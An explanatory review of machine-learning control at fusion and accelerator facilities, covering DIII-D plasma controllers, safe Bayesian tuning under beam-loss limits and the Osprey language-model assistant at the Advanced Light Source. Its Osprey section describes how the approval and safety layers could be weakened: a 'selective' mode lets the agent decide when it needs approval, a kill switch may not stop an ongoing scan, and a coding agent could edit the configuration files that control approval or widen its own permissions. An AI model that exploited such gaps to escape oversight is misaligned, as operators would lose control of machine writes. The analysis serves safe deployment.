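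The RL controller leaves the most decisions to learned software. It is meant to follow a pressure target and create an internal transport barrier, a layer inside the plasma that slows the escape of heat. Its developers first designed the method for DEMO, a planned demonstration power plant, and trained the DIII-D version in a fast plasma simulator called RAPTOR. On the machine, one network estimates the strength and width of the barrier and selects one of three others, which sets the three heating powers. Another step divides the beam power among individual beams, because the Level 2 program cannot accept separate totals for central and off-centre heating.

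Only the hard-coded limits constrain the network's output before it becomes the request. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* shows the measurements, the selected network and the commands for one shot, 204975, but gives no success rate or number of failed shots. The result demonstrates that the controller can run inside the framework, but it is little evidence of the controller's reliability.

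The tearing-mode controller is easier to inspect because it separates prediction from action. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained its predictor on 6,050 DIII-D shots, of which 1,476 contained tearing modes. They used survival regression, which medical statisticians use to estimate how long patients will live. Here it estimates the probability that a tearing mode will start within a chosen time. In tests, the predictor scored 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

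A simple rule then assigns the gyrotrons. Normally they all drive current off-centre, which this type of plasma needs. When the tearing probability passes 10%, the first gyrotron switches to the q = 2 surface, at 20% the second follows, and so on. A filter smooths the probability so that one bad reading does not swing the mirrors. People can read the tolerance for risk directly from these thresholds, whereas in the 2024 controller it was part of the trained network, and changing it meant loading a different one.

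The team tested the system over 11 shots. In the first, without the controller, the predicted risk rose at about 2.3 seconds and a tearing mode appeared at 2.7 seconds. In three later shots under the same unstable conditions, the controller redirected the microwaves and no tearing mode developed. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) reports that everything except the aim of the microwaves stayed constant, so the comparison with the uncontrolled shot is fair, though three shots are a small sample.

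Farre-Kaga and colleagues report a success rate of 82%, which is the share of the 11 shots predicted correctly, not the share in which tearing modes were avoided. Both failures came at lower plasma current, where a different instability appeared first and triggered the tearing mode. The predictor could not detect that instability because the team had left magnetic fluctuation signals out of its inputs. Omitting them was sensible for training, since the team had used the same signals to label the tearing modes and worried that the model would rely on them too heavily.

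Published warning times differ. Farre Kaga told Nuclear News that a model predicts the tearing mode about 200 milliseconds in advance, while in the 2025 study most of the correct warnings in the test data came more than 500 milliseconds ahead. According to that study, redirecting the microwaves and changing the plasma takes roughly 200 milliseconds. Most of the correct warnings therefore leave ample time, but a warning less than 200 milliseconds before onset is probably too late to use.

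*A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) later applied a different detection method to shot 199607, one of the three successes, and found renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds, after the suppression. Both accounts may be right, because Farre-Kaga and colleagues count a tearing mode only if the magnetic fluctuations exceed 12 gauss for 50 milliseconds.

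The team also examined why the predictor gave its warnings, using Shapley analysis, which divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. A high electron temperature in the core raised the predicted risk most, while rotation lowered it, which fits what physicists already believed. However, they ran this analysis on a second model that used only the plasma profiles, because strongly related inputs make the method ambiguous. The explanation therefore describes a model similar to the one that controlled the machine. It also explains the model's predictions, which is weaker than evidence about what causes tearing.

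Of the remaining experiments, the edge-burst predictor has the narrowest permissions. It estimates the likelihood of a burst of energy from the plasma's edge, typically about 100 milliseconds ahead, and another part of the control system selects the response. To test the connection, users can replace the prediction with an artificial signal, which they need to turn off afterward.

The wave controller detects Alfvén eigenmodes, waves that fast particles drive in the plasma, and adjusts the beam power in proportion to the error:

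ΔP = K × (target amplitude − detected amplitude)

If the waves are stronger than the target, ΔP is negative and the power falls. Users choose the gain K, and the software limits both the power and how quickly it can change. The detector recognises five kinds of wave, but the team adjusts the beams using only the two kinds whose detection is most useful. Staff can load new detector weights through the operators' interface during an experiment. This lets them try another version quickly, but it also means the system's behaviour can change within the same approved limits.

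The profile controller aims for a target shape of the plasma's density and rotation from centre to edge. A network compresses the profiles into about ten numbers whose changes are simple enough to predict, and an optimizer finds the best settings every 20 milliseconds. The optimizer takes the hardware limits into account, so it looks for the best settings that the equipment can deliver. The cautious RL controller of 2024 lacked information about these limits and kept commanding reductions that the system could not make.

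### When the hardware does not follow

A well-chosen request from a higher-level controller can also fail if the lower levels don't carry it out correctly. *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2026) describes software called ECHO that receives a target from PACMAN for where the microwaves should heat the plasma. ECHO then chooses the mirror angle and power of each gyrotron. It starts with 250 candidate arrangements and keeps, combines and alters the best ones over 25 generations, which takes about 17 milliseconds.

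The main advantage is that PACMAN can work without information about which gyrotrons are working. When one fails, ECHO receives a fault signal and redistributes the heating among the others. It did so successfully in shot 205838. In shot 205907, ECHO calculated a good new arrangement after a failure, but an error had left the mirrors unresponsive. The calculated match to the target recovered anyway, because the calculation used the angles ECHO had requested rather than the actual ones. Rothstein and colleagues therefore describe this as a simulated demonstration. An operator who watched only the calculated match would have thought the problem was solved. The accident at cERL had a similar cause.

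ECHO also responds differently from a physics operator when a target is impossible to reach. In another shot, the team lowered the magnetic field until about half of the target was out of reach, and ECHO kept delivering the closest match it could find. This is helpful if that match is still good for the plasma, but a person or another system has to decide whether to abandon the target.

### Permitted commands that are wrong for the plasma

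PACMAN's safeguards work well against a narrow class of bad commands. If a network's command exceeds the maximum power, the clamp reduces it. If an instrument stops updating, the models that depend on it stop too, and if two controllers try to use the same beams, neither gets control of them. These checks do not require understanding the network, so they are useful for any model that developers may add later.

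They offer much less protection against a command that is within range but wrong for the plasma at that moment. Seo and colleagues found that raising the pressure usually makes tearing more likely but sometimes makes it less likely. The same increase in beam power can therefore stabilise one plasma and destabilise another, so no fixed maximum can block the harmful increase and still allow the helpful one. A tighter range isn't necessarily safer either, as the shot with the preset minimum showed. PACMAN also clamps the command to each device separately, although the danger often comes from the combination of commands.

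The input checks have a similar gap. A density measurement that is 10% too high is recent and greater than zero, so it would pass the kinds of checks the developers describe. When Seo and colleagues varied the density by 10% in their model, the estimated tearability changed by about 20%, which could easily move it across a threshold. The tearing predictor's errors in the two low-current shots need not have involved a faulty measurement, because its inputs did not include the information it needed.

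Closing this gap would require an assessment of the plasma itself, from a source that does not miss the same problems as the controller. For tearing modes, a conventional detector of magnetic fluctuations could provide part of this assessment, but only after the mode has begun. Farre-Kaga and colleagues propose also giving future predictors the fluctuation signals, which should help with the failures they saw. The planned ramp-down sequences would give the system a better response than withholding a command, but they still need a reliable trigger.

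The input problem will be harder in power plants. Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, expects radiation to degrade the plants' instruments and heating systems, so a controller that stops whenever a measurement is missing might stop often. Kim, Bortolon and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Advances Toward Intelligent Tokamak Operation*, propose virtual diagnostics, in which software estimates what a failed instrument would have measured. The tearing predictor already depends on a neural network for its temperature and density profiles. An estimated profile always arrives on time and looks plausible, so a check for missing or stale data will pass it even when it is wrong. A system that uses such estimates would also need to check each estimate's uncertainty and stop the controller when that uncertainty is too large.

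## Bayesian optimizers that tune accelerators under beam-loss limits

Accelerator settings can become less effective within a week as temperatures change, magnets retain some magnetization from earlier settings and parts wear out, so operators retune their machines regularly. At the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California, they adjust dozens of settings by hand, which takes time away from each visiting team's experiment, according to *Bayesian optimization of a free-electron laser* (2019).

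An optimizer can search faster, but it has to try each setting on the real machine. A bad setting sends particles into the walls of the beam pipe, where they make the equipment radioactive and may damage it. If the loss monitors detect too many stray particles, the machine protection system stops the beam. A Bayesian optimizer can avoid some of these shutdowns because it estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so it can rule out settings for which it has too little data.

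### From measurements to the next setting

*Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (Roussel, Edelen and colleagues, 2023) divides each round of Bayesian optimization into three steps. The optimizer updates its model with the measurements so far, defines a score for possible next settings, and finds the highest-scoring setting to try on the machine.

The model is usually a Gaussian process. For any setting, tried or untried, it gives a mean μ, which is the predicted result, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues compare it to a string pinned at a few points. Close to a pin, the string's position is nearly certain, but far from any pin it could be almost anywhere. A formula called the kernel determines how quickly the certainty fades. A common one is:

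k = exp(−d² / 2l²)

Here d is the distance between two settings, and l is the length scale, roughly the distance over which results stay similar.

Suppose results average 0 and typically vary by 1, and the optimizer has made one exact measurement, with a result of 2. The prediction for another setting is μ = 2k, with uncertainty σ = √(1 − k²). Half a length scale away, the prediction is 1.8 ± 0.5. Two length scales away, it is 0.3 ± 1.0, which is hardly better than having no measurement.

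The score has to balance settings that look good against settings that might turn out to be even better. One widely used score is the upper confidence bound:

UCB = μ + βσ

The multiplier β is often 2. If the aim is a brighter beam, and the model predicts 50 ± 2 for one setting and 45 ± 10 for another, their scores are 54 and 65. The optimizer tries the second setting, even though the first has the better prediction. If the result is poor, the uncertainty around that setting shrinks, its score falls, and the search moves elsewhere. Favoring uncertain settings helps the optimizer find good solutions in few steps but also makes a bad step more likely.

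### Adding a loss limit

To respect a limit, the optimizer builds a second model that predicts losses. Safe Bayesian optimization accepts a setting only if the predicted loss plus a multiple of its uncertainty stays under the limit:

μ_loss + βσ_loss ≤ limit

With a loss limit of 100 and a multiplier of 2 on the uncertainty, a setting with a predicted loss of 80 ± 5 passes, because 80 + 10 is 90. A setting at 70 ± 20 fails, because 70 + 40 is 110. Its predicted loss is lower, but there is too little data to rule out a loss above the limit. The optimizer favors uncertain settings when searching for a better beam, but uncertainty in the predicted loss makes a setting more likely to fail the loss check.

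A more common method multiplies each setting's score by the probability that it will stay under the limit. The setting at 70 ± 20 has a 93% chance of staying under 100, so it would lose only 7% of its score and might still be chosen, with a risk of about 1 in 15 of exceeding the limit in that single step. Roussel and colleagues note that this method makes violations less likely but still allows them.

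The stricter method needs at least one setting that operators already know to be safe. Measurements there reduce the uncertainty about neighbouring settings, some of which then pass the test, so the set of permitted settings grows. SafeOpt, the algorithm that introduced this approach, guarantees safety at a chosen level of confidence if its assumptions about how steeply the losses can change are correct.

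### Early tests at the Paul Scherrer Institute

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tested the approach on two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute: the High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA), whose beam carries 1.3 megawatts, and SwissFEL, an X-ray laser. Interlocks already protected both machines from damage. The team wanted to avoid triggering them, because restarting takes time and operators often treat crossing the limits as unacceptable. "Safe" in this work therefore means only that the optimizer should rarely trigger an interlock.

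Searching many settings at once requires a lot of calculation, so the team's algorithm alternates between two simpler searches. It first takes measurements close to the best setting found so far, then searches along a line in the most promising direction. In the main version, each new setting can differ from the current best by at most 10% of the allowed range.

HIPA has 224 signals that can interrupt the beam, mostly from loss monitors and sensors on the collimators, which trim the beam's edges. The team's recommended configuration models each signal separately and keeps a 10% margin below its limit. Where a signal had a warning level, the team used that as the limit instead of the level that trips the beam. They also scaled the model so that an untested setting counts as unsafe until nearby measurements show otherwise.

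The first test used about a twentieth of the normal beam current and five focusing magnets, which the team had deliberately put slightly out of tune. Nelder-Mead, a classical search method with no safety rule, tripped the beam at step 12, and an unconstrained Bayesian optimizer tripped it at step 19. The safe versions all reduced the losses to about the same low level without a trip.

At full current, with 16 magnets, the main version finished two runs without a trip, but another version meant to be safe, which adjusted one magnet at a time, tripped the beam after 110 steps. For this experiment the team used an earlier configuration that reduced the 224 signals to the worst one and had no safety margin. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that this combined signal changed too abruptly for the model, or that a noisy monitor was very close to its limit. A margin helps with noise because the model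 predicts average loss, and a single reading can exceed the limit even when the average is just under it. The paper's headline figures of 16 parameters and 224 constraints come from this experiment, so the safety check behind them was cruder than a reader might assume.

When a setting causes a trip at HIPA, the machine protection system stops the beam before the measurement registers, so the optimizer receives no beam-loss value for that setting.

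At SwissFEL the optimizer adjusted the beam's target positions in the undulators, the rows of magnets that produce the X-rays. The team combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint and saw no losses during tuning. The optimizer reached similar X-ray energies with and without a limit on step size, but without the limit the energy often dropped sharply along the way, which matters if operators want to tune during a visitor's experiment. On HIPA, optimization without the limit also took about 1.5 times as long, because the feedback loops needed more time to settle.

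SuperKEKB, a collider at KEK, takes a similar precaution. According to *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the collider's optimizer starts in a small region and widens it in directions that improve particle injection into the ring. It also moves to each new setting gradually, because an abrupt change could make the machine abort the beam.

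### The Fermilab Booster

The Booster at Fermilab is a 50-year-old ring that accelerates protons to 8 gigaelectronvolts for experiments and for the laboratory's larger accelerators. An upgrade called PIP-II will increase the Booster's beam intensity by about 40%, and the share of the beam lost must fall by half. Simulations do not yet predict accurately where the losses occur, so Fermilab expects to tune the real machine extensively.

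In *Optimization of the Fermilab Booster Using a Hybrid Bayesian and RL Framework*, Kuklev, Eldred and colleagues report that in early tests the standard Bayesian optimizer several times fell far outside its constraints on efficiency, the share of protons that survive acceleration. This did not surprise the team, because the optimizer used the common method of weighting scores by the probability of meeting the constraints. But one bad shot can exceed the Booster's trip limits, and the team wanted to collect data while the machine was serving other users.

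They decided against SafeOpt because it performs poorly with so many settings. Instead, they kept the standard constraints and added five risk terms, which they can switch on as needed.

| Risk term | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| Soft risk threshold | Penalises settings as the predicted risk rises |
| Hard risk threshold | Excludes settings above a fixed level of risk |
| Uncertainty limit | Avoids settings for which the model is too uncertain, even if the prediction is good |
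| Trust region | Keeps the search near settings with known results |
| Pessimistic prior | Assumes a poor result where there is little or no data |

Risk thresholds, uncertainty limits and trust regions overlap, but each guards against a somewhat different failure. In the earlier example, a setting with a predicted loss of 20 ± 30 would pass the risk threshold, because 20 + 2 × 30 is only 80. An uncertainty limit would exclude it, because a prediction that uncertain is close to a guess, and the uncertainty itself may be wrong. A trust region helps when the prediction for a distant setting is wrong but has a small uncertainty, which the other two would not catch.

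An optimizer with all these terms may stay where it is and learn little. The team therefore added a boundary bias, which pulls the search towards the limit where the model's uncertainty is low. They call this "edge walking". The bias did not increase the number of violations on a set of test problems. The paper gives no formulas or numerical thresholds for any of the terms, so another facility could not copy the safeguards directly from it.

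The first run with the new terms adjusted 24 quadrupole magnets, which focus the beam. The team raised the beam intensity from 50% to 75% and then 100% of its normal operating level without any beam aborts. Starting at half intensity limits the harm from a bad setting, since the same fractional loss puts fewer protons into the equipment. But data from half intensity can't fully replace a test at full intensity, because protons repel one another more strongly in a denser beam, which changes where they are lost.

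A full optimization with 48 quadrupole settings then improved the transmission efficiency by 0.4%. Because the efficiency was already high, this small gain cut the losses by a larger percentage. If the efficiency had been 95%, for example, a rise to 95.4% would have cut the losses by 8%, still far from the halving that PIP-II needs.

The team also moved losses from several critical locations to a collimation region without reducing efficiency. The best observed improvement in the loss margin was 25%, which gives the machine more room before a monitor trips the beam. Kuklev, Eldred and Balcewicz had already reported both gains in August 2025 in *Fermilab Booster beam loss modelling and rebalancing using Bayesian methods*.

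The scripts that change the magnets also monitor the machine protection system and pause if the beam permit is lost. The pause keeps them from changing magnets while there is no beam to measure and from feeding meaningless readings into the model. The interlocks protect the Booster with or without this pause. The paper does not specify whether a person has to approve the restart.

The group is also developing an RL controller to keep proton injection into the Booster efficient as conditions drift. To train it, they collected about 2,000 measurements while varying 12 settings, with looser constraints so the data would include some drops in efficiency. They fitted a Gaussian process to these data and trained the controller on that model, limiting each action to 5% of a setting's range. On the learned model, the controller recovered full efficiency from many random starting points. Tests on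 the real machine were still in progress when the paper appeared.

*Optimization of Fermilab Booster using hybrid Bayesian/RL framework* (Kuklev, Eldred and Balcewicz, 2026) describes using the Bayesian model as a safety veto over RL controllers. However, if the veto relies on the same data used to train the controllers, the two could share an error, as Ariane's two computers did.

### What a probabilistic limit guarantees

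A safe optimizer guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true loss is below the calculated bound. The value of δ depends on the multiplier applied to the model's standard deviation. With a multiplier of 2 and a perfectly accurate model, a setting at the edge of the permitted region has a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. If an optimizer took 50 such steps with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would be 68%. Most steps are not at the edge, but a boundary bias moves the search closer to it.

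A larger multiplier reduces the risk but slows the search, and the theoretical guarantees often require larger values than people use in practice. Kirschner and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 along with their margin and step limit, so their good results support the combination of safeguards, not the probability calculation alone.

The guarantee also depends on the model's assumptions. In an artificial example from Kirschner and colleagues, the length scale is too long, so the model treats losses as changing more slowly than they do. It marks too wide a region as safe after one measurement, and the optimizer soon tries a setting that breaks the limit. The group's software plots the predicted safe region during the run so that an experienced operator can notice when it looks too wide. They warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in ways that the algorithm's assumptions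 do not cover.

Drift undermines the guarantee in another way, because a measurement that is correct when the optimizer takes it can be misleading later. Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues observed this at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center in New Mexico (*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, 2026). They adjusted seven settings for the strength and timing of the electric fields in the first part of a linear accelerator to reduce the total reading of 88 loss monitors. Before each run they trained the optimizer's model on past operating data, simulations or both.

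A Bayesian optimizer chose the settings for the first 50 steps. The software then switched to extremum seeking, a method that continually oscillates each setting at its own frequency and drifts towards lower losses without using a model. The table gives the losses relative to their starting level.

| Data used for the initial model | Highest loss in the Bayesian phase | Average loss in the last 20 steps |
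|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Simulation and past week | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Past week | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Simulation and past month | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Past month | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Past three months | 1.23 | 0.75 |

All six runs ended with losses about 25% lower. Beam current stayed within roughly 2% of its initial value in the runs that recorded it, so the optimizer had not lowered the losses by delivering much less beam. But the three runs whose models included data from more than a week earlier increased the losses at first. In this case, adding older data made the models less accurate for the machine's current state. The team had time for only one run with each model, so the exact differences are uncertain, though the pattern is consistent.

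The increases stayed small partly because the optimizer could only take small steps. To comply with existing safety guidelines, the team limited each step to 0.02% in field strength and 0.05 degrees in timing, and fixed an overall range for each setting. These limits do not depend on the model's predictions, so they work even if the model is wrong, but they cannot ensure that losses stay low, since many small steps in a bad direction add up. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that real operation would need more attention to safety than step limits and fixed ranges provide.

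Roussel and colleagues describe models that include time, or a known cause of drift such as cooling-water temperature, as an extra input. Old measurements then count for less, so the uncertainty about a setting grows again as its data age. The optimizer still has to take measurements faster than the machine changes, so it can't adapt in time to a sudden fault.

Uncertainty estimates can also fail under drift. *ML-based Optimization/Control for SLAC's Accelerators* (Edelen, 2024) shows beam-size predictions from an ensemble of neural networks after conditions had changed. The estimated uncertainty roughly indicated that the predictions were unreliable, but it did not cover the actual error. A limit based on the prediction plus twice the estimated uncertainty would have been too lenient, although these models were neural networks rather than Gaussian processes.

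The interlock has to stay, with its limits unchanged. The optimizer predicts the loss before a step and measures it afterwards, often several seconds later. If a power supply fails between steps, the prediction is useless, but a loss monitor can still stop the beam. In the failed run at HIPA, the model predicted that a bad setting was safe, and the interlock stopped the beam as intended. The optimizer's limits should be stricter than the interlock's, as they are at HIPA, so that a small error in the model leads to a warning rather than a trip.

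### Everyday tuning

Operators at many facilities now run optimizers from the control room using two open-source programs from SLAC, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026). Xopt contains the algorithms, and Badger is the graphical interface that connects them to the machine. The Los Alamos team also ran its tests through Badger.

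Users can specify constraints on the settings and the measured results, such as a maximum beam loss. Edelen reports that at LCLS the software reached an X-ray pulse energy 15% higher than hand-tuning had achieved. At the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, the software took 15 minutes to reach a beam lifetime of 41 hours, the longest ever seen there. These are selected successes from a talk, so they don't show how often the tools fail.

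CERN and GSI, a heavy-ion laboratory in Darmstadt, Germany, developed a similar tool called Geoff, the Generic Optimization Framework & Frontend. Each tuning task is a separate plugin, as Madysa, Appel and colleagues explain in *Geoff Developments in 2025*. An expert can define the task once, including what the optimizer may change and what it should improve, and operators can reuse it. By 2022 Geoff had 19 uses across almost all of CERN's accelerators, but none at the LHC, according to *Geoff as Contribution to the ARTIFACT Project*.

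Many users of these tools do not need a Bayesian method. Appel, Bajzek and colleagues, in *Automation of GSI Key Beam Manipulations with AI Methods*, used Geoff to reduce losses when injecting ions into GSI's SIS18 ring. A classical optimizer called BOBYQA adjusted nine settings and cut losses to 15%, compared with 45% after manual tuning, in runs of 15 to 20 minutes each. In a first trial on the machine, a Bayesian optimizer that combined 14 simulations with 11 real measurements reduced losses from about 45% to 35%. It adjusted only five settings and was limited to 25 iterations, so the two results are not a fair comparison.

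GSI is interested in the Bayesian method mainly because it may need fewer trials on the machine. A classical optimizer often causes high losses early in its search, which is dangerous with uranium beams because of the radiation. Trying some settings in a simulation first avoids some of these losses.

At Canada's TRIUMF laboratory, a physics model of the ISAC accelerator calculates the focusing, and the optimizer handles only the steering, which the model can't predict reliably. *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) reports that tuning this way takes up to about four to six times fewer steps than having the optimizer do both. The split also limits what the optimizer is allowed to change. If the machine trips, the system automatically inserts a metal cup near the particle source to block the beam.

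SACLA, an X-ray laser in Japan, has perhaps the clearest record of routine use. Its staff introduced their own optimizer in 2020, and Iwai (2026), in *ML-driven Automated Tuning of SACLA XFEL*, calls it a "must-have" for operators, who use it for daily tuning. Operators work from templates for different purposes and sections of the machine. For each device, a template lists the allowed range, the waiting time after a change and the control command. The template is therefore a written limit on what the optimizer may do, and people decide its contents before the search begins. The staff are also considering an AI agent for tuning and operation. If that agent could edit the templates, it could widen its own permissions, which today's optimizer cannot do.

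## A language-model assistant at the Advanced Light Source

Operators at the Advanced Light Source (ALS), the Berkeley synchrotron, already use a language-model agent that staff call the Accelerator Assistant. It takes a request in ordinary English and writes its own program to carry it out, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance, whereas an optimizer such as SACLA's searches within a range that people set beforehand.

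The ring supplies more than 40 beamlines, so losing the beam for even half an hour disrupts many experiments. Finding the right control among its 230,000 process variables is also difficult, and operators often have to call in a specialist. Hellert and colleagues demonstrated the assistant on a task that needs a custom script but comes up too rarely for anyone to have written a permanent tool. Users can reach the assistant from every control-room station or remotely, under their own login. The language model runs either on a processor inside the control-room network or at an outside company, which is reached through a gateway that the laboratory manages.

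The assistant is built on Osprey, an open-source framework that connects an agent to a control system and adds approval steps and limits. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), in *Osprey*, describe its original design as "plan-first", meaning that the agent writes a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of every step, before it calls any tool. Many other agents choose one action at a time, so an early mistake can spread through the later steps, and a person has few chances to review the whole job before something irreversible happens.

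### From a request to a plot

The published experiment concerned insertion devices, the magnet arrays that make the electrons give off bright X-rays. Changing the gap between the magnets changes the X-rays and also affects the electron beam. A physicist wanted to know whether the beam's vertical size showed hysteresis, meaning that it depended on whether the gap had been opening or closing as well as on the present gap.

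The physicist asked the assistant to find the smallest and largest gap of every device over the previous three days, then move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the beam. The physicist specified 30 positions across the range, a five-second wait after each move, five readings at five per second, and a plot. The precaution of scanning only recently used gaps came from the physicist's wording, not from the software.

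The assistant first condensed the request into a task description and judged whether the task needed each tool. It then wrote the plan. A small language model converted "last three days" into dates, and a component called PV Finder turned phrases such as "ID gap" into exact PV names. PV Finder searches a database of about 10,000 important PVs using only a fixed set of lookup functions.

With the names and dates settled, the assistant retrieved the old gap values and wrote three Python programs. The first calculated the range for each device, the second ran the scan, and the third drew the plots. For each program, the model described what the code should achieve, defined the form of the results, and then wrote the code. Hellert and colleagues split the work this way because asking for code in a single step can produce brittle or overcomplicated programs.

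| Stage | What the assistant does | What could stop or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Lists every step | A person can approve, edit or reject steps if plan review is on |
| Dates and PV names | Translates the physicist's words | A person who spots a wrong date or name |
| Old gap values | Reads the archive | Read-only access prevents any change to the machine |
| Scan program | Writes code that moves the gaps | Automatic code analysis, then an operator's approval |
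| Scan | Moves the devices for about an hour | Limits on PVs and values, where staff have set them, and the machine's own interlocks |
| Plot | Draws the results | A physicist who doubts them |

The plots were consistent across all the devices and showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected. The assistant also saved its code, data and logs, so others can check how it produced each plot.

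Translating words into PV names is a weak point, because a wrong name can still be permitted. If PV Finder had chosen the wrong beam-size signal, every movement would have stayed within its limits and the machine would have been safe, but the plots would have been wrong. Such an error is harder to notice when the expected result is no hysteresis, because a signal unrelated to the gaps would also show none.

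### What the assistant may change

The assistant's default mode is read-only and covers searches, analysis and plots. A second mode lets its programs write to the control system, and the ALS has configured it to require an operator's approval for all write access. For the scan, the operator approved the whole program rather than each movement.

A facility can also list the PVs that Osprey may write to, list others that it must never write to, and set a range of values for each. Hellert and colleagues mention these limits as a feature that helps other facilities adopt the framework, but don't specify which ones applied to the gap scan.

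Approval works best for a single command, which an operator can judge almost at a glance. Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, which describes a newer version of the software, gives the example of an operator who asks for 0.5 amperes more in a steering magnet. The agent finds the PV, reads a present value of 1.2 amperes and requests 1.7. The software checks that writing is switched on and that the new value is within the magnet's minimum, maximum and step-size limits. It then shows the operator the PV and the value, and writes only if the operator agrees. Because the same operator asked for the change, this step can catch the agent's misunderstandings more easily than the operator's own mistakes.

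Programs are harder to check because they may calculate their values while they run. In the same version, the limit check before approval therefore covers only single writes. Osprey's own write function checks each value as a program sends it, but if a program called EPICS directly, the code analysis, the operator, the network restrictions or the limits in EPICS itself would have to catch it.

Users can also change how much approval Osprey requires. In the 2025 version, they could type a command to switch plan review on or off during a session. The newer version has three settings for each tool: always ask a person, never ask, or "selective", which the documentation explains as "ask Claude to decide". The selective setting therefore lets the agent decide when its own actions need a person's approval.

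Osprey's *Human Approval*, a guide to the earlier version, used "selective" in a safer sense, to mean that each function followed its own configured rule. The guide recommended this setting for production. Staff who kept it after an upgrade could give the decision to the model without intending to.

### Four safety layers

At an accelerator conference in May 2026, Hellert (2026), in *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control*, presented four layers of protection that Osprey uses:

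- **Isolated code generation.** The language model produces only text, in a sandbox with no direct access to the control system.
- **Human approval.** A person can confirm the plan, the code or the individual write.
- **Checks during execution.** An intermediate program compares every write with the list of allowed PVs, the permitted values and a limit on how fast they may change.
- **Isolated execution.** The programs run in restricted environments, and gateways separate these from the rest of the network.

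Osprey also logs every interaction, command and error. The third layer should refuse an out-of-range value even if an operator approves it by mistake, but the operator has to notice a wrong value that is within range.

Hellert calls the layers independent. In *Status of Osprey*, a paper for the same conference, Hellert, Martino and colleagues go further and state that no single misconfiguration can give the agent unmediated access to the machine. The layers do work in different ways, and a model does not gain access to more PVs by writing bad code. But staff control both the switch for all writes and the approval rules through configuration files, so one badly edited file could weaken two layers. A coding agent edits files as part of its normal work, so the facility also has to keep these files out of the agent's reach.

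The guide to the earlier version lists a common problem in which approval requests do not pause execution because the component that saves the agent's progress is missing from the configuration. The guide describes Osprey's defaults as "fail-secure", but a fail-secure system would refuse to run without that component. Although the other layers might still block a bad command, a facility should test that the approval step stops the agent, and repeat the test after every upgrade.

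The newer documentation calls the switch for all writes a "kill switch" and describes it as a check made before each tool call. An hour-long scan may be a single call, so the switch might not stop one that has already started. Neither the documentation's overview nor the paper on the experiment explains how an operator would interrupt such a scan, or what would happen to devices halfway through it. An operator could presumably stop the process by other means, but would then have to return the gaps to suitable positions.

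### An agent that the facility can replace

The first version of Osprey had its own software for interpreting tasks, choosing tools and writing plans. By May 2026 the team had replaced that software with Anthropic's Claude Code. A facility can choose a language model from more than ten providers by changing one setting, and the team is also evaluating alternatives to Claude Code.

Hellert and colleagues explain in the status paper that coding agents now change significantly within weeks, too fast for a small team to keep up. The facility keeps control of the operator's screen, safety checks, tool servers and equipment connections. A Department of Energy workshop had recommended building on general-purpose agents in this way, with read-only access by default and human approval of writes.

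This arrangement is sound for safety because the limits remain in place when the agent changes. It also fits the advice from Du and colleagues to treat an agent as a fallible operator. But a new agent might pick the wrong PV more often, or write programs that are harder for an operator to read, without breaking any limit. The status paper describes no test that a replacement has to pass before it is used in the control room.

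The hysteresis measurement used planning software that the team has since retired, so it supports the general approach but did not test the agent that facilities now install.

### How much one measurement can show

Hellert and colleagues report that the assistant cut preparation time about a hundredfold. They estimate that an expert would typically need several hours to write and debug the scripts, whereas the assistant needed a few minutes. The measurement itself still took about an hour because its speed depends on the equipment. Each position takes about six seconds, so 60 positions take at least six minutes per device.

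Suppose the manual preparation takes three hours and the assistant's takes three minutes. Preparation is then 60 times faster, but the whole job is slightly less than four times faster, falling from four hours to just over one. The manual figure is also an estimate, not a timed measurement, and the 2025 Osprey paper puts the same work at "a couple of hours". It is also unclear whether the few minutes include the operator's review. If reading the code carefully took another ten minutes, preparation would be only about 14 times faster. That would still be very useful during a fault, when operators need a new analysis quickly.

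The claim about safety has less support. According to the paper, the assistant "strictly upheld" the safety constraints that apply to operators. The evidence is that the ALS required approval for writes and that the measurement finished with sensible results on every device. The paper does not report how many other tasks the team tried, how often an operator corrected or rejected a plan, or whether any check blocked a command. If no check had to block a command, the experiment shows only that the assistant behaved well on that occasion, not that the checks would have worked.

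A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, because an assistant that failed a third of its tasks would still pass most single demonstrations. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar tasks fail, the team would need about 300 successes in a row. Staff could learn about the checks much faster by deliberately giving the agent a misleading PV name, asking for a forbidden value or removing the approval component. They could run these tests on a simulated machine first and record which layer stopped each command.

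### Spread to other accelerators

Osprey has spread quickly despite this thin record. The status paper counts seven Department of Energy accelerator facilities that have adopted it, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI-boosted particle accelerator operations & design* counts eight. Berkeley Lab reports that fusion facilities and major observatories are adopting it too.

At the Fermilab accelerators, the agent helped with troubleshooting. It compared old logbook entries with a database of machine parameters and live readings, and within minutes found that an explanation in the logbook did not match the machine's configuration. Fermilab's experts confirmed this. The task shows that an agent can be useful just by reading, but that old records could mislead it if it did not check them against the machine.

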